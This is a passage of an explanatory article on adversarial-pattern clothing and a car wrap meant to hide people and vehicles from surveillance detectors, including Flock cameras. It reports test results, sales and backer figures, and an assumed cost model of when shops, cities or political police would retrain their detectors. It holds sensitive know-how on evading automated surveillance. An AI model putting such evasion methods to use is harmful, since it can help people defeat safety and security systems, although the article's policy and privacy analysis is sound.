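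Only five of the 11 models tested detect people. *DarkCogswell* (hamradio.my, 2026) lists four others that detect faces and two that match faces to identities. One of the person detectors came from cameras already in use. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) traces that model's file to Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read number plates for police forces and private customers.

TechSpot reports that Swearingen's patterns have defeated all 11 models. Swearingen told Fast Company that he can beat any one model but is still searching for a single pattern that works against many at once. A buyer who walks past several kinds of camera needs such a pattern.

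He presented the project at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas, on 7 August 2026, and started a Kickstarter campaign the same week with a goal of 5,000 dollars. It had raised more than 130,000 dollars when he appeared on the Shared Security Podcast on 31 August. The last reported total, from 4 September, a day before the campaign closed, is 194,103 dollars from 1,138 backers. The average is about 171 dollars per backer, which the wearer in the worked example would earn back in 43 outings.

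The line consists of a neck gaiter, a T-shirt, a sweatshirt, stickers and patches. Fast Company reports a run of 50 for each item. That is only enough garments for 150 people, so either Swearingen has since enlarged the runs or most backers pledged for something else.

Each noRecognition item carries a pattern generated for one buyer. Dividing wearers among designs protected groups of 250 in the garment model, and noRecognition shrinks those groups to one. If every pattern needed its own retraining, the operator in the worked example would have to spend 50,000 dollars to save 175 dollars, so it would never retrain. Swearingen also keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that operators can't train on them.

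One system made all the patterns, so a detector trained on a few noRecognition shirts might handle most of the others, as Ad-YOLO did with unseen patches from a single procedure. hamradio.my also calls the project open source. If that includes the pattern generator, a vendor could produce as many training examples as it liked, and hiding the best designs would do little to protect wearers.

### In simulation and on the road

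The figures for noRecognition's clothing come from simulation. hamradio.my reports that patterns covering the whole garment hid people from the model taken from deployed cameras in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7%, and from an ordinary YOLOv5 detector in 90%. The people in the tests had played no part in the design of the patterns. Swearingen compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, because covering a body in any dark cloth can cause some misses. The 61.7% appears to be the total before he subtracts those misses.

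Real cloth will probably do worse. The 2020 T-shirt fell from 74% in simulation to 57% on camera, and a proportional drop would bring 61.7% down to about 48%. Petrelli and colleagues similarly concluded that digitally altered images work well against face recognition but don't capture the complexity of a live system. The 61.7% figure also counts single images, so it doesn't estimate the chance of getting past a camera unseen.

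In the best-documented physical test, Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes car videos, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he said at the time of Def Con. The video came out a few weeks later, and Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes a much narrower success.

Without the pattern, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says the camera saves no photo if its confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too. Carscoops calls the result a "wildly impractical proof of concept", since the driver could not see out of the covered windows and any human could spot the car at once.

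The number plate stayed in view. As Bitdefender points out, hiding it would be illegal. If the camera saves nothing below its threshold, the visible plate matters less, because there is no photo from which anyone could read it. But a camera that records continuously would capture both the plate and the pattern, and a later search could find them.

The test used a car, so we can infer little from it about how well a shirt would work. It does suggest that a detector can work from whatever the pattern leaves uncovered. To match the coverage of the Yaris, a person would need to cover her head and legs as well as her torso, and 2 dollars per outing would then be too low an estimate of the discomfort.

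### How many people wear these clothes

Cap_able told The New York Sun that it had sold between 50 and 100 garments directly to customers. The first batch of its T-shirt could have added another 100. Yelo Pomelo, which sells on Etsy, told the Mozilla Foundation that it had made 3,400 sales over six years, but not all of its products are meant to confuse recognition software, and they don't share one design. noRecognition's 1,138 backers are the largest single group of known size.

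These numbers all overstate how many wearers any one operator sees. Cap_able's sales are spread mainly across the United States, Canada and the European Union, so a typical city may have no customers. Some buyers may also never wear the garment, whereas the worked example assumes they wear it 100 times.

The number of wearers could rise quickly. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the fashion brand Vollebak, says in Ynetnews that one celebrity wearing such a garment to a big event would be enough to make the style popular. This would be bad for people who already own that design, since many new wearers could make retraining worthwhile for the operator.

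### What a missed person costs

A shop loses almost nothing when its cameras miss an ordinary customer, since the visitor count is off by one. The loss becomes serious only if the customer steals something and the alert would have prevented it. If this happens on one missed outing in 500 and the goods are worth 100 dollars, the average loss per missed outing is 20 cents.

Failing to detect a wearer matters to a city if that person is fighting, or has fallen and needs help. If that happens on one outing in 10,000 and each missed alert costs the city 20,000 dollars, the city loses an average of 2 dollars per outing. The operator of a system built to read number plates loses even less when it overlooks a pedestrian.

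A political police force is in a different position because the people hiding from it may be the people it wants to find. Didero mentions reports that Hungary used face recognition against participants in Budapest Pride. A force that wants a list of everyone at a march might count each person it misses as a loss of 500 dollars or far more.

The table applies the operator's side of the model to these three losses. All its values are assumed, including the retraining costs of $10,000 and $50,000. As in the worked example, the wearers make 100 outings past the operator's cameras, the new detector arrives after 30 of them, and retraining cuts the added chance of a miss from 60% to 10%.

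| Operator | Assumed loss per missed outing | Wearers needed if retraining costs 10,000 | Wearers needed if retraining costs 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0.20 | 1,429 | 7,143 |
| City | 2 | 143 | 715 |
| Political police | 500 | 1 | 3 |

With 50 to 100 Cap_able garments in circulation, neither the shop nor the city would retrain its model, even if every owner lived nearby. The political police would retrain theirs at either price.

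noRecognition's result depends on whether one retraining covers all its patterns. If it does, 1,138 wearers are too few for the shop but more than enough for the city. If each pattern needs separate work, the city would save only 70 dollars by defeating one of them and would leave them all alone. The political police would save 17,500 per pattern, so they would still pay 10,000 for each but not 50,000.

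These thresholds are low because the assumptions are generous to the operator. If wearers pass the city's cameras on only one outing in ten, the city needs as many wearers as the shop in the table, and 1,138 is no longer enough. But a vendor with many customers can add up the wearers across all of them, which lowers the number each customer needs again.

The result also depends on the assumed 60%. Suppose the pattern hides people on only 10% more outings than plain clothes do, and gives no advantage after retraining. The city then needs five times as many wearers before it responds. But wearing the garment isn't worthwhile either, because a 10% chance of gaining 10 dollars is worth only 1 dollar, less than the 2 dollars of discomfort. Some patterns may escape retraining because they don't work well enough to give the city a reason to respond.

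Operators with a lot at stake also have other options. A police force can tell its officers to watch for loud patterned clothing, which costs much less than retraining the system, and a government can ban masks, as Hong Kong did. RAND, an American research organisation that studied such attacks for the US military, recommends combining data from different kinds of sensor, so that a pattern that fools one is less likely to fool the whole system. A shop is unlikely to buy thermal cameras to find a few hundred people in patterned clothing, but an army might well buy them for other reasons.

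### What vendors have announced

No vendor appears to have announced retraining a detector against a particular garment. NtechLab came closest to a public reaction when it said its software could already find the faces in Cap_able's video, implying that no response was necessary.

Flock announced changes in August 2026, the month of Swearingen's demonstration. *Flock Announces Band-Aids Meant To Remedy Totally Predictable And Widespread Abuse* (Hughes, 2026) describes them as a response to a long run of stories about people misusing the system. In 2022, the trade publication Biometric Update urged developers to train their models on adversarial patterns as these evolve, but its article, *New adversarial mask designs evade facial recognition systems*, doesn't show that any developer did so.

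Vendors may have responded to the shirts even though none has announced it. DeFlock The USA notes that camera software changes constantly, and a vendor can add a few thousand pictures of patterned shirts to its next training run without telling anyone. An announcement would confirm that the shirts had worked and alert designers that they needed a new pattern. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a vendor has responded, as with Fawkes and Microsoft.

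Publicity may also lead a vendor to respond, even if few people wear the pattern. Customers who see a video of a car evading a camera may start to doubt the product. If the video raises the chance of losing a $200,000 contract by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is $20,000, and a retraining that costs $10,000 pays for itself before anyone has worn the pattern in the street. The contract value and the percentage are assumptions, but they show how publicity can prompt a response that a small number of buyers would not. Swearingen needed publicity to raise his money, and Flock's customers could watch the same video.

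Vendors may be ignoring the clothes, which would seem reasonable given the shop's figures. An outsider could find out by filming someone in a garment and running the same footage through the camera's software before and after each update. That would require access to the model inside the camera, which a vendor may not want to give.
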